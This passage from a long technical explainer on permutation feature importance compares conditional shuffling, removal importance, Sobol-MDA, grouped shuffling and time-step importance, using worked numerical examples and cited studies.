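- conditional importance = E[L(y, f(x̃, z))] − E[L(y, f(x, z))], where x̃ comes from the conditional distribution of x given the record's own z.

In the earlier example, y = x₁ + x₂ + noise, both inputs have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the model has learned both coefficients exactly. Among records with the same x₂, x₁ averages 0.9 × x₂ and has a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If x₁ is shuffled only among these records, the real value and its replacement vary independently around this average, so their mean squared difference is 2 × 0.19 = 0.38, compared with 2 under ordinary shuffling.

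Half of the 0.38 comes from randomness in the replacement values. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reduce this part by drawing several replacements for each record and averaging the model's predictions before computing the loss. With k draws, the score approaches 0.19 × (1 + 1/k), which is 0.38 for one draw and 0.21 for ten. They can therefore recover the total Sobol part, 0.19, by halving the score from a single draw.

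### What the lower score means

The 0.38 measures what x₁ adds once x₂ is known. It is not a cleaner estimate of the 2, because the model in this example makes no extrapolation errors.

Strobl and colleagues illustrate the difference with hospitals. Hospitals with more complications after surgery also have higher mortality, but the link disappears when researchers compare equally ill patients. A model might still use the complication rate as a stand-in for severity, and ordinary shuffling would then give the complication rate a positive score. If severity is also a feature, the complication rate's exact conditional score would be zero.

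Boulesteix, Janitza and colleagues (2014), in *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature*, say that a high ordinary score for such a stand-in is "not outright wrong", because importance has more than one meaning. The score may surprise users who expect it to behave like a regression coefficient, which describes a feature's effect with the others held fixed.

Conditional scores can be surprising too. Suppose we add an independent feature x₃ with variance 1 and a coefficient of 0.5 to the running example. Its conditional score is 2 × 0.5² = 0.5, while x₁ and x₂ score only 0.38 despite having twice its coefficient. As the correlation between x₁ and x₂ approaches 1, their scores approach zero. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* rejects conditional scores for this reason. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*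 argues that their suitability depends on the purpose. Someone looking for each feature's unique contribution to house prices may want floor area and number of rooms to score lower because they overlap, while someone looking for useful predictors may not.

### A grid made from the forest's own splits

Strobl and colleagues introduced conditional permutation importance for random forests in 2008. Few records match exactly on every other feature, so they shuffle among similar records instead, and they use the forest to decide which records are similar. For each tree, the procedure is:

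1. Measure the tree's accuracy on its out-of-bag records.
2. Choose which other features to hold fixed. In their simulations, Strobl and colleagues chose those with a correlation of at least 0.2 with the feature of interest.
3. Find every value at which the tree splits one of these features, and apply each split to all the records. Together, the splits form a grid.
4. Shuffle the feature of interest within each cell of the grid, and measure the accuracy again.
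5. Subtract the new accuracy from the old one.

The forest's score is the average over all trees. Suppose a tree splits homes by whether they are in the old town and then, for old-town homes only, by whether they have more than two rooms. The grid applies both splits to every home, which gives four cells, and floor areas move only between homes in the same cell.

Some dependence remains within each cell. In the running example, we can divide the records into equal-sized groups by x₂ and shuffle x₁ within each group:

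| Number of groups | Score of x₁ |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary shuffling) | 2 |
| 2 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.45 |
| No limit (exact conditional score) | 0.38 |

Very small groups cause a different problem. If a group has only two records, half of all shuffles leave both values in place, which halves the average score.

Strobl and colleagues tested the grid on the 12-feature design that Nicodemus and colleagues later reused. In that design, the correlated features x₁ to x₄ have coefficients of the same size as the independent features x₅ to x₈ (5, 5, 2 and 0), which makes it easy to see how correlation affects the scores.

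Over 500 repetitions, ordinary shuffling favoured the correlated group, as it did for Nicodemus and colleagues. When the grid restricted the shuffling, x₁ and x₂ scored almost the same as x₅ and x₆. The scores of x₃ and x₄ fell, but remained too high compared with those of x₇ and x₈. Strobl and colleagues suggest this is because the trees use the uncorrelated features less often and lower in the tree. The conditional scores also varied less between repetitions.

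They count the closer match with the coefficients as a success, but exact conditional scores would be quite different. The other three correlated features predict x₁ so well that only 13 percent of its variance is left, so an accurate linear model would give x₁ a conditional score of 6.6 and x₅ a score of 50. The near-tie suggests that the grid removed only part of the dependence, enough to offset the forest's bias toward correlated features.

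The effect on real data was modest. Strobl and colleagues used 104 chemical properties of 310 amino acid sequences to predict whether each sequence would bind to a target. The top few properties stood out under both methods. Polarity at the third position rose from 11th to 7th, overtaking two properties of the eighth position that were correlated with influential features. Nobody knows the correct ranking, so the example shows only that the choice of shuffling can change it.

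In *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, Debeer and Strobl (2020) revised the method and its implementation, and let the analyst adjust the threshold in step 2. Lowering the threshold holds more features fixed, which moves the score away from the ordinary one and closer to the exact conditional one.

### Choosing what to hold fixed

*Relative Feature Importance* lets the analyst choose a set of features, G, to hold fixed. The replacement values then come from the distribution of x among records with the same values of G. An empty set gives the ordinary score, and the set of all other features gives the conditional score.

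The set can also include a variable that is not one of the model's inputs. Suppose a model predicts hospital mortality from the complication rate alone, and the analyst later obtains data on severity. The complication rate may have a high ordinary score. If it adds no information about mortality once severity is known, its importance relative to severity is zero, which shows that the model was using it as a stand-in for severity.

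Relative importance doesn't prevent extrapolation, however, because the shuffled values stay realistic only in relation to the features in G. If the model also used the patients' average age, shuffling complication rates among hospitals with equally ill patients could still pair a rate with an age that it never occurs with.

### Other ways to draw realistic values

The grid requires a random forest, but later methods work with any model. Molnar and colleagues proposed one that divides the data into subgroups with similar feature distributions and shuffles within each. They say its scores can be true to both the model and the data. Each subgroup also gets an ordinary score, so an analyst could see how much temperature matters to bicycle rentals in winter and in summer. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) points out that the method assumes the data can be separated into such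 subgroups. If two features rise together smoothly, as in the running example, splitting the data into a few groups removes only part of the dependence.

**Regression with shuffled residuals** avoids groups altogether. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, train a second model to predict the feature from the other features. They then shuffle only the residuals, the parts that this model can't predict:

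new value = predicted value + another record's residual.

If x₂ is 2 in the running example, the predicted x₁ is 1.8. A record with an actual x₁ of 1.5 has a residual of −0.3. If shuffling gives it another record's residual of 0.5, its new x₁ is 2.3, which is still realistic for an x₂ of 2.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that this works if the residuals are independent of the other features and the second model approaches the correct average as its training data grow. Normally distributed features meet the first condition, but house data may not, because room counts probably vary more among large homes than among small ones. A small flat could then receive a villa's residual. The method can also produce impossible values, such as 2.3 rooms.

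Shuffling residuals fails completely for the sine and cosine of a random angle. When the sine is 0.9, the cosine is about 0.44 or −0.44, so the best prediction is 0, as it is for every other sine. Each residual is therefore the cosine itself, and shuffling the residuals is the same as ordinary shuffling. Chamma and colleagues also describe a version that trains a random forest to predict the feature and draws replacements from the observed values in the record's leaves. In this example, it could draw a value near either 0.44 or −0.44.

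Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, use **knockoffs**. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature, made without looking at the outcome, such that swapping the two leaves the joint distribution of the features unchanged. The model predicts once with the original and once with the knockoff, and a statistical test compares the losses. The method works with any model and loss, but it needs valid knockoffs. Chamma and colleagues warn that even a small error in the knockoffs' distribution can cause large errors in the test.

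Other samplers model the distribution of the features and generate new values from it. The simplest treats the features as jointly normal. It is fast but limited to continuous features, according to *xplainfi*, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues say it does poorly in practice because the covariances are hard to estimate. Adversarial random forests learn to generate records that a forest can't distinguish from real ones. They can handle both numbers and categories but take more computing. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025) adds a setting for how strictly the new values must fit the other features, so the score can also lie between the ordinary and the conditional one. Normalizing flows, a type of neural network for modelling distributions, have a sound theoretical basis but need a lot of training data.

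### Null features and false discoveries

Researchers often use importance scores to decide which features matter at all. Chamma and colleagues show that ordinary shuffling can fail at this however many validation records there are. Suppose the outcome is x₁ plus noise, and x₂ is a null feature with a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. From a limited training set, a linear model learns 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂. By the covariance formula for linear models, the ordinary score of x₂ approaches

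2 × 0.1 × Cov(x₂, y − 0.9x₁) = 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.018.

Adding validation records only makes it more certain that the score is 0.018 rather than zero, so x₂ will eventually pass a significance test for importance unless the analyst retrains the model on more data. The score would also be 0.018 if the model had learned 1.1x₁ − 0.1x₂.

With exact conditional replacements, x₂ scores zero on average for both models. Since x₂ adds no information about the outcome once x₁ is known, a realistic replacement has the same relationship to x₁ and the outcome as the original. Each model therefore does equally well with either.

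Chamma and colleagues tested this with neural networks, counting a feature as important if its p-value was below 0.05. A valid test should wrongly select about 5 percent of the null features. In the first experiment, they generated 300 records with 100 features in ten correlated blocks. Only five features, each from a different block, affected the outcome. As the correlation within blocks rose from 0 to 0.8, ordinary shuffling selected too many null features, while conditional shuffling still selected about 5 percent of them. But both methods ranked the relevant features above the null ones about equally well, so an analyst who only needs that ranking may gain little from conditional shuffling.

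A larger comparison used 1,000 records, 50 features, a correlation of 0.8 and five kinds of outcome. Residual shuffling controlled false discoveries with both neural networks and random forests, as did knockoffs and removal importance. Ordinary shuffling and the grid method of Strobl and colleagues did not control them reliably. The grid method's result is consistent with the grid removing only part of the dependence. However, knockoffs, removal importance and residual shuffling with random forests all missed many relevant features, while residual shuffling with a neural network found most of them.

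The difference was smaller on data from the UK Biobank, a large health study. Chamma and colleagues took the real features of 8,357 volunteers and simulated an outcome, so they knew which features mattered. Both kinds of shuffling kept false discoveries at the target, which the researchers attribute to the low correlations between most of the features. In a second test, they predicted the volunteers' real ages, and conditional shuffling rejected 16 of the 66 brain measurements that ordinary shuffling had selected. Some of the 16 may be false discoveries, but there is no way to check.

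### Does the sampler only move the problem?

Conditional importance avoids predictions for unrealistic records, but it requires a model of how each feature depends on the others, and that model could be just as wrong. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* argues that the conditional distributions are unknown in practice and hard to estimate when there are many features. Hooker and colleagues, who favour conditional methods, acknowledge the extra modelling in the subtitle of their 2021 article, "variable importance requires at least one more model".

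Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that the second problem is often easier. Features from the same measuring device may have a simple relation to one another even if their relation to the outcome is complex. Records with unknown outcomes can also help train the sampler.

Their main reply is a theorem about null features, called **double robustness**. The score of a null feature approaches zero if either the sampler or the prediction model is right. If the sampler is right, the model predicts equally well with the replacements as with the originals, however it uses the feature. If the prediction model is right, it ignores the feature, so even unrealistic replacements can't change its predictions.

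We can see this by giving the sampler a wrong slope. The correct slope is 0.9 in both examples, and the sampler shuffles the residuals from whatever slope it is given.

| Slope used by the sampler | Null x₂, model 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ | Null x₂, model x₁ | Relevant x₁, model x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0 (ordinary shuffling) | 0.018 | 0 | 2 |

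When the model and the sampler are both slightly wrong, the null feature scores only 0.0004, because the two errors multiply. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that, for linear models with normally distributed features, the average score of a null feature shrinks with the square of the number of training records. Ten times as many records make the score about a hundred times smaller. For removal importance, the score becomes only ten times smaller, because the errors of two separately trained models have to cancel out.

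The theorem doesn't cover relevant features. As the last column shows, a poor sampler can give them scores that are much too high, even with a perfect prediction model. Double robustness therefore supports using conditional scores to identify which features matter, but not to measure how much.

The part of the theorem that relies on the sampler also assumes that the model's predictions change smoothly, but a random forest's predictions jump at every split. The part that relies on the model holds for any replacement values, so it also applies to ordinary shuffling. Conditional sampling makes a difference when the model still relies somewhat on null features, as in the example of Chamma and colleagues.

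### Moving values only a short way

*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* proposes a measure that needs no sampler. It changes each value only slightly, so the records stay close to real ones. For floor area, the steps are:

1. Divide the floor areas into short intervals with about the same number of homes in each.
2. For a home between 60 and 70 square metres, predict the price once with an area of 60 and once with 70. Keep its other features unchanged. The difference is the local effect for that home.
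3. Average the local effects in each interval.
4. Add up these averages from the smallest areas to the largest, which gives a curve of price against area.
5. Compute the variance of the curve over all the homes.

For a linear model, the result is the squared coefficient times the feature's variance, regardless of the correlations. In the running example, x₁ scores 1 whether the correlation is 0 or 0.9. These scores are half the ordinary permutation scores, so the two methods rank a linear model's features in the same order.

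Averaging in step 3 can hide interactions, because effects in opposite directions cancel out. A second version keeps the local effects separate. It links homes that are in neighbouring intervals and have similar other features, builds many curves instead of one, and measures the variance across all of them. In a neural network trained on 17,333 hours of bicycle rentals in Washington, the working-day feature scored 0.09 in the first version and 0.56 in the second (as square roots of the variances). This feature matters mostly in combination with the hour, because the rush-hour peaks disappear on non-working days.

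The paper compares this second version with ordinary shuffling on 10,000 simulated records. Features x₁, x₂ and x₃ had equally strong effects of their own, and x₁ and x₂ also interacted, so x₁ and x₂ should score about the same and rank above x₃. The correlation between x₂ and x₃ was 0.9, and x₄ had no effect. The table gives the square roots of the scores.

| Feature | Shuffling, neural network | Shuffling, random forest | Local effects, neural network | Local effects, random forest |
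|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2.31 | 2.29 | 1.63 | 1.69 |
| x₂ | 2.32 | 1.87 | 1.63 | 1.65 |
| x₃ | 1.58 | 2.01 | 1.14 | 1.24 |
| x₄ | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Both models explained about 97 percent of the variance in cross-validation. Yet shuffling ranked x₃ above x₂ in the random forest, while the local effects gave the expected order in both models. The forest predicted much less accurately than the network on records outside the range of the training data, which probably explains the difference.

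Neural networks also had trouble with only 200 records and two almost identical features. Over 100 repetitions, the average scores from both methods were close to the expected pattern. But the scores from shuffling varied about four to six times as much as the other method's. In the most extreme repetition, one feature scored 0.20 and the other 0.93, although they should have been almost equal.

Local effects are calculated without the outcome, so they don't measure the same thing as permutation importance. Like SHAP, they show how strongly a feature changes the predictions, whether or not it makes them more accurate.

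## Is it better to retrain without the feature, or to shuffle correlated features together?

Conditional shuffling keeps records realistic, but it requires a model of how each feature depends on the others. Removal importance needs no such model. The analyst deletes the feature's column, trains a new model on the remaining columns and measures how much the error rises. The analyst can also keep the existing model and shuffle correlated features together, so that they stay consistent with one another. Retraining is better for deciding whether to keep a feature, while shuffling together is better for studying a model already in use.

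### Retraining

Lei and colleagues gave removal importance its usual name, LOCO (leave one covariate out), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016). They train one model with the feature and one without it, using the same records and method, then compare the models' errors on new records.

In the running example (y = x₁ + x₂ + noise, where x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9), the best model without x₁ predicts 1.9x₂, and the error rises by 1 − 0.81 = 0.19.

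A variant called **permute-and-relearn** shuffles the feature's column in the training data and then trains a new model. The shuffled column is noise, so the new model should learn to ignore it. The analyst tests this model on real records, which avoids predictions for unrealistic ones. This method has an advantage over deleting the column because it keeps the number of features the same. In a random forest, for example, deleting a column makes the other features more likely to be candidates for each split, which changes the trees even if the deleted feature was useless.

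Hooker and Mentch also consider condition-and-relearn, which replaces the column with realistic values before retraining. The four measures give x₁ these scores:

| Measure | New model? | Score of x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Removal importance | yes | 0.19 |
| Permute-and-relearn | yes | 0.19 |
| Condition-and-relearn | yes | 0.19 |
| Conditional permutation importance | no | 0.38 |

Hooker and Mentch prove that, for linear models whose features depend on each other linearly, all four methods agree up to a factor of 2, apart from small estimation errors. The factor comes from the randomness of the replacement values and doesn't change the ranking. The theorem as printed also doubles the scores of the two relearning methods. But in the proof, the relearned model approaches the model without the feature, so these scores should equal removal importance, as in the table.

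The four measures also agreed in practice when Hooker and Mentch applied them to their ten-feature test, using ten datasets of 200 records. Apart from chance variation, they ranked the features in the same order for random forests, neural networks and linear models. All four lowered the scores of the correlated pair, which ordinary shuffling had raised in the forests and networks.

Ordinary shuffling and permute-and-relearn also gave different results on real bicycle rental data. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest to predict the logarithm of hourly rentals from 14 features, then compared the ordinary out-of-bag ranking with the permute-and-relearn ranking. Many features had similar ranks, but temperature looked important under ordinary shuffling and quite unimportant after retraining. A new forest can presumably recover most of the same information from the "feels like" temperature,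 the month and the season, which are also in the data.

Someone who shortlisted features by their ordinary scores might have chosen temperature over the year, and Hooker and Mentch warn that such choices could harm later analysis. Temperature's low score after retraining means that the forest can predict almost as well without that column, not that cyclists ignore the temperature.

However, retraining doesn't make every comparison reliable. Hooker and colleagues added noise features to a linear problem with ten features. Each noise feature had a correlation of 0.7 with one of the original features but added no information about the outcome, so a significance test at the 5 percent level should have flagged the noise features in about 5 percent of runs.

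With permute-and-relearn, the test often flagged the added features far more than 5 percent of the time, especially when there were many of them. Shuffling also destroyed their correlation with the original features, which can change how well a forest predicts even if no information is lost. Hooker and colleagues say that tests based on dropping features have the same weakness. The rate stayed close to 5 percent when the replacement values came from the true conditional distribution or from knockoffs.

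### Which model does the score describe?

Fisher and colleagues object that removal importance compares two models and so doesn't measure how much either one relies on the feature. They call it "algorithm reliance" because the two models share only the training algorithm.

The objection is clearest when x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ and the existing model is 2x₁. This model relies entirely on x₁, which has a permutation importance of 8. If we delete x₁ and retrain, the new model can use x₂ instead, so removal importance is zero. That zero would badly mislead an auditor who wants to know whether a court's risk model uses a defendant's race, because it could mean only that another model could have used a proxy for race.

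Retraining without a feature can also change which other features the model uses. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) considers methods that select a few features before fitting a model. If one feature is unavailable, such a method may select a largely different set, so the change in error reflects both the missing feature and the changes to the rest of the set.

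Supporters of retraining reply that they want to describe the data, and the two models are only a means of doing so. *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency* (2025) sets out this view, following a framework by Williamson and colleagues in which a feature's importance is the difference between the predictive power possible with all the features and that possible without it. This difference exists whether or not anyone has trained a model. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes it as, up to scaling, a version of R² that doesn't assume a linear relation.

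Under squared error, we can get the same quantity without retraining if the existing model is the best possible one. Ewald and colleagues note that averaging such a model's predictions over realistic values of a feature gives the predictions of the best model that doesn't use that feature. In the running example, averaging and retraining both give 1.9x₂.

This reply works if we want to know what a feature adds to the available information, but it doesn't help the auditor, who is asking about a particular model that may be far from the best possible one.

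### Removing a feature from a forest without retraining

Retraining requires a new model for every feature. For random forests, the time to train each model also grows with the number of features, so doubling the number of features makes the total training time about four times as long.

Removal scores are also noisy. We can average a shuffling score over many shuffles of the same test records, but once the column is gone, there is nothing to reshuffle. Altmann therefore averaged removal scores over ten random splits into training and test records. With 100 features, this would require training 1,010 models.

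Bénard and colleagues avoid retraining with **Sobol-MDA**, which cancels a feature's splits in the existing trees. Suppose a tree first splits homes at 80 square metres, then splits the smaller homes by whether they are in the old town and the larger ones by whether they have more than four rooms. To remove floor area, Sobol-MDA sends every home down both sides of the first split.

An old-town home with three rooms then ends up in two leaves, one for small homes in the old town and one for large homes with at most four rooms. The training homes that reach both leaves are the old-town homes with at most four rooms, whatever their size. Their average price becomes the new prediction. The method uses no made-up floor areas, so it creates no unrealistic homes.

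Sobol-MDA does this for the out-of-bag records of every tree, averages the trees' predictions and measures the rise in the forest's error. Dividing this rise by the outcome's variance gives an estimate of the total Sobol index. Bénard and colleagues prove that, for forests with slightly modified splitting rules, the estimate approaches the true index as the amount of data grows. They also show that the computing time doesn't depend on the number of features.

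They tested it on their earlier example with five features, in which ordinary shuffling wrongly put x₁ and x₂ first. With 3,000 records, the results were:

| Feature | True total Sobol index | Sobol-MDA | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| x₄, x₅ | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| x₁, x₂ | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Retraining and Sobol-MDA both ranked the features correctly. But for the four correlated features, the retraining scores had a standard deviation of 0.04 over ten repetitions, compared with 0.01 for Sobol-MDA.

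That extra noise determined the result of their simulation with 200 features, of which only five affected the outcome. Sobol-MDA ranked those five highest in 90 percent of runs, while retraining never did. Bénard and colleagues attribute retraining's failure to the procedure they used, that of Williamson and colleagues, which splits the data several times, so the result is weaker evidence about retraining in general. On two real datasets, repeatedly dropping the lowest-scoring feature produced more accurate forests with Sobol-MDA scores than with scores from retraining or ordinary shuffling.

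### Two copies that both look useless

Removal importance, whether estimated by retraining or by Sobol-MDA, can be low for each of two correlated features even when losing both would greatly increase the error. In the running example, removing either feature raises the error by 0.19, but removing both raises it by 3.8, the whole variance of x₁ + x₂. If the correlation is 0.99, the individual scores fall to 0.02 and the joint score rises to 3.98. An analyst who dropped every feature with a score below 0.1 would then lose everything the model could predict.

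Dropping one feature at a time is much safer. At a correlation of 0.9, removing x₁ and retraining raises the removal score of x₂ from 0.19 to 3.61.

Altmann found the same problem in the Boston housing data, using six of the features and a random forest. The scores are ratios of the error after the change to the error before, so 1 means no effect. The share of residents with low social status scored 4.3 when shuffled and 1.75 when removed. After Altmann added an exact copy of this column, each copy scored about 2.4 when shuffled, and the number of rooms took first place. Under removal, both copies appeared unimportant.

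Altmann added noise to the copy, which lowered its correlation with the original column to about 0.88, and the original's removal score rose again. Under shuffling, the original scored 3.3 and the noisy copy scored 1.2.

*Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) attributes the problem to leaving out only one feature at a time, which misses what a group of features contributes together. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* recommends leaving out several features at once when they form a group. This works, but it again requires training a new model for each group.

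### Shuffling the features together

Grouped shuffling puts correlated features in the same new order, as with the columns of a one-hot encoded category, so the values of x₁ and x₂ in each row still come from the same record. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) defines a group's score as the rise in expected loss when the group's values come from an independent record.

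For the model x₁ + x₂, the joint score is twice the variance of the sum:

2 × Var(x₁ + x₂) = 2 × (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9) = 7.6.

Shuffled separately, the two features score 2 each, or 4 in total. The missing 3.6 comes from their covariance. When we shuffle only x₁, the model still has the right x₂, and no single shuffle shows what happens when both are wrong in the same direction. The single scores are the same whatever the correlation, but the joint score is not:

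| Correlation | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 7.6 |

At a correlation of −0.9, the joint score is lower than either single score because the two features largely cancel out in real records, and shuffling them together preserves that cancellation.

Hooker and Mentch point out that none of their single-feature measures reveals the joint score. Conditional scores don't reveal it either. In this example, a conditional score of 0.38 means the correlation is either 0.9 or −0.9, so the joint score could be 7.6 or 0.4. They consider the most reliable check to be removing or shuffling pairs of features together and then retraining the model.

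Joint scores also don't depend on how a model divides its weight between copies. When x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, the models 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ − x₂ give x₁ scores of 8, 2 and 18. If we shuffle the copies together, they stay equal, so all three models make the same predictions and the pair scores 8 in each.

*The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups of Features* (2025) found similar stability with a different importance measure. In its simulation, only one of two features determined the outcome. As the correlation between them rose to 1, their importance scores became equal, but the group's total importance stayed constant.

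If a group of features is independent of all the others, the scores from joint shuffling and joint removal differ only by the usual factor of 2 for an accurate model under squared error. In the running example, shuffling gives 7.6 and removal gives 3.8. Retraining then has little advantage, and shuffling takes much less computation.

But the group has to include every feature that is strongly tied to the others. For the bicycle data, Altmann recommends shuffling the weekday and working-day columns together. The public-holiday column belongs in the group too, because if it stays in place, a holiday can still receive the values of a normal working Wednesday.

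A joint score also doesn't show which member of the group matters, and it can be high simply because the group is large. In an exact linear model, ten independent features with coefficients of 0.5 and variances of 1 have a joint score of 5, while a single feature with the same variance and a coefficient of 1.5 scores 4.5. Au and colleagues propose also scoring how much a group contributes when no other group is available, which can identify a group that predicts well by itself but overlaps with the rest.

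Some groups are obvious from the meaning of the columns, such as readings from the same sensor. *From Counting Stations to City-Wide Estimates* (2024), which estimates bicycle traffic across a city, scores whole groups of features this way. It trains a model for each fold of a cross-validation, shuffles one group at a time in several copies of the test data, and averages the changes in performance. When the groups aren't obvious, the analyst has to find them in the data.

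### Choosing the groups by clustering

scikit-learn shows one way to do this with the breast cancer data, which contain 30 measurements of cell nuclei. Many of them, such as radius, perimeter and area, are closely related. This is the earlier example in which the random forest was accurate but no single feature seemed to matter. The manual's solution is to keep one feature from each correlated group:

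1. Compute the Spearman correlation of every pair of features. This is the correlation of their ranks, so it also captures curved relations that always rise or always fall.
2. Turn each correlation into a distance, 1 minus its absolute value. Features with a correlation near 1 or −1 are then close together.
3. Merge the closest features into clusters, and the closest clusters into larger ones. The example uses Ward's method, which favours compact clusters.
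4. Plot the merges as a tree diagram and choose a distance at which to stop merging. The example uses a cut-off of 1.
5. Keep the first feature in each cluster, train a new forest and compute permutation importance again.

The new forest had the same 97 percent test accuracy as the original, so it did not need the discarded features. Because the close substitutes are gone, shuffling can show which of the remaining features the new forest relies on.

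But the example chooses the cut-off by looking at the diagram. A lower cut-off leaves more near-copies in the model, and these can still mask one another's importance. A higher one may discard features that have useful information of their own. A cut-off of 1 doesn't correspond to any particular correlation, because Ward's method measures distances between whole clusters. Checking the accuracy after retraining can reveal a cut-off that is too high, but not one that is too low.

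The choice of which feature to keep is arbitrary too, since the example keeps whichever comes first in the table. If that is the radius, its new score reflects information that the perimeter or area could have supplied, so a doctor shouldn't conclude that the radius matters more than they do. Rank correlation can also miss a group of related features, such as the sine and cosine of a random angle.

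An analyst who has to explain the original forest can keep all 30 features and use the same clusters, shuffling the features in each cluster together. This requires no retraining and doesn't depend on which feature comes first, but the joint scores still depend on the cut-off. Repeating the analysis with several cut-offs shows whether the main groups keep their ranks.

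## How is the method used to find which time steps matter?

A hospital that wants to predict which patients will deteriorate might have 24 hourly readings of five signals, such as heart rate and blood pressure, for each of 500 patients. The data form a 500 × 24 × 5 array. Each patient's record is a table with one row per hour, or time step, instead of a single row.

Hourly readings have an order and change gradually, so it often makes sense to shuffle larger pieces of each table together. We could also flatten each table into a row of 120 columns and shuffle one column at a time, as before.

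### Four ways to shuffle the block

| What we shuffle | Example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| One feature at one step, across patients | Heart rate at 23:00 | Does the model rely on this signal at this hour? |
| All features at one step, across patients | All five signals at 23:00, moved together | Does it rely on anything measured at this hour? |
| One feature's whole history, across patients | All 24 heart rates, moved together in their original order | Does it rely on this signal at any hour? |
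| One feature's values in time, within each patient | A patient's own 24 heart rates in a new order | Does it rely on the order of the values? |

Reordering a patient's heart rates doesn't change their average, minimum or maximum, so a model that uses only the average would make the same predictions. Reordering would change the predictions of a model that detects a rising heart rate.

Goswami, Manuja and Leekha (2020), in *Towards Social & Engaging Peer Learning*, studied a neural network that predicts whether a child listening to a story is about to lose attention. The network uses three-second recordings of signals such as head movement and pupil size, with 30 readings per second. To rank the signals, they swapped whole series of readings between recordings, keeping the readings within each series in their original order.

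To test whether order mattered, they reordered the time steps of the ten most important signals and trained a new network on the result. The original network would have received jagged series unlike any in its training data, and its error could have risen for that reason alone. The new network could still learn from averages and other properties that don't depend on order.

All these shuffles require a given step to mean the same thing in every record, such as the fifth hour after admission or the fifth hour before the prediction. Forecasters usually count backwards and call the steps lags, so lag 1 is the value one step before the forecast. They also tend to cut one long series into overlapping records. Two 24-hour records that start an hour apart share 23 hours, so 1,000 records cut this way contain much less independent information than records from 1,000 patients.

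### A heat map of signals and hours

To see which signals matter at which hours, we can apply the usual procedure to every cell of the 24 × 5 table. For each cell, we shuffle that signal's values for that hour among the validation patients and leave everything else unchanged. We then colour the cells by their scores. With 20 shuffles per cell and 500 validation patients, this takes 1.2 million predictions.

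A rise in error at one cell means the values at that hour helped the model even though it had all the other hours, and a fall means they hurt. Either can be due to chance, which is a bigger problem with 120 scores than with five. If no cell mattered and we tested each at the 5 percent level, we would expect six false alarms.

In *Time Aggregation and Model Interpretation for Deep Multivariate Longitudinal Patient Outcome Forecasting*, Norgeot, Lituiev and colleagues (2018) made such a map for people with rheumatoid arthritis. Their neural network predicted whether a patient's disease would be under control at the next visit. Because visits were irregular, the researchers divided each patient's history into three 100-day windows and kept the latest value of each variable in each window.

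For each variable and window, they replaced every test patient's value with a random one from the same variable and window in the training set. They did this 20 times, averaged the AUC and computed its relative change:

relative change = (average AUC after replacement − original AUC) / original AUC.

A higher AUC is better, so important cells have negative values on this map. A drop from 0.80 to 0.76, for example, is a change of −5 percent.

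Recent windows mattered more than distant ones. Past disease activity scores mattered most, followed by prescriptions of the steroid prednisone, and blood markers of inflammation mattered little. Norgeot and colleagues interpret a new steroid prescription as a sign that the disease is currently out of control, so the map doesn't show that steroids make the disease worse. The test set had only 116 patients, so small differences between cells may be due to chance.

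Researchers still score single time steps. *Climate-Driven Mortality Forecasting Using Deep Learning* (2026) predicts excess deaths in French regions and scores average temperature separately at lags 0, 1 and 2, shuffling each 1,000 times across all the test observations. Lags 0 and 2 were the second and third most important features, at about 8 to 9 percent each. The score for lag 1 varied much more between shuffles, which the paper takes as a sign that the model's reliance on it differs between regions and age groups. But this variation comes from different shuffles of the same test set, so scoring each region and age group separately would test this more directly.

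### Why neighbouring steps mislead

Temperatures at successive lags are usually similar, as are a patient's heart rates at 22:00 and 23:00. This correlation between a series and its own earlier values is called autocorrelation. It makes the problems with correlated features especially severe, because almost every step has a near-copy on either side.

Suppose the heart rates at 22:00 and 23:00 each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. One outcome depends on their average and another on the change from 22:00 to 23:00. Two linear models have learned these relations exactly. By squared error, the scores are:

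| The model uses | 22:00 shuffled | 23:00 shuffled | Both shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of the two hours | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| The change between them | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |

For the model that uses the average, the two single scores add up to 1.0, about half of the joint score. Shuffling one hour leaves the other in place, and that hour still gives the patient's approximate heart rate.

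More frequent measurements make this worse. If the model averages 60 almost identical readings taken a minute apart, each reading has a coefficient of 1/60 and a score of about 0.0006. Shuffling the whole hour together gives a score of almost 2. A minute-by-minute heat map could therefore look blank even though the model relies heavily on that hour.

The model that uses the change between hours has the opposite problem, as did the earlier model of sudden weight gain. Shuffling one hour raises the standard deviation of the changes from 0.45 to 1.41, so each single score is five times the joint score.

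The calculation also assumes that the models remain accurate after such jumps. A neural network trained only on gradual changes may respond unpredictably to a sudden one, which can raise the score further. In the middle of a series, replacing a single value creates two jumps, one before it and one after it.

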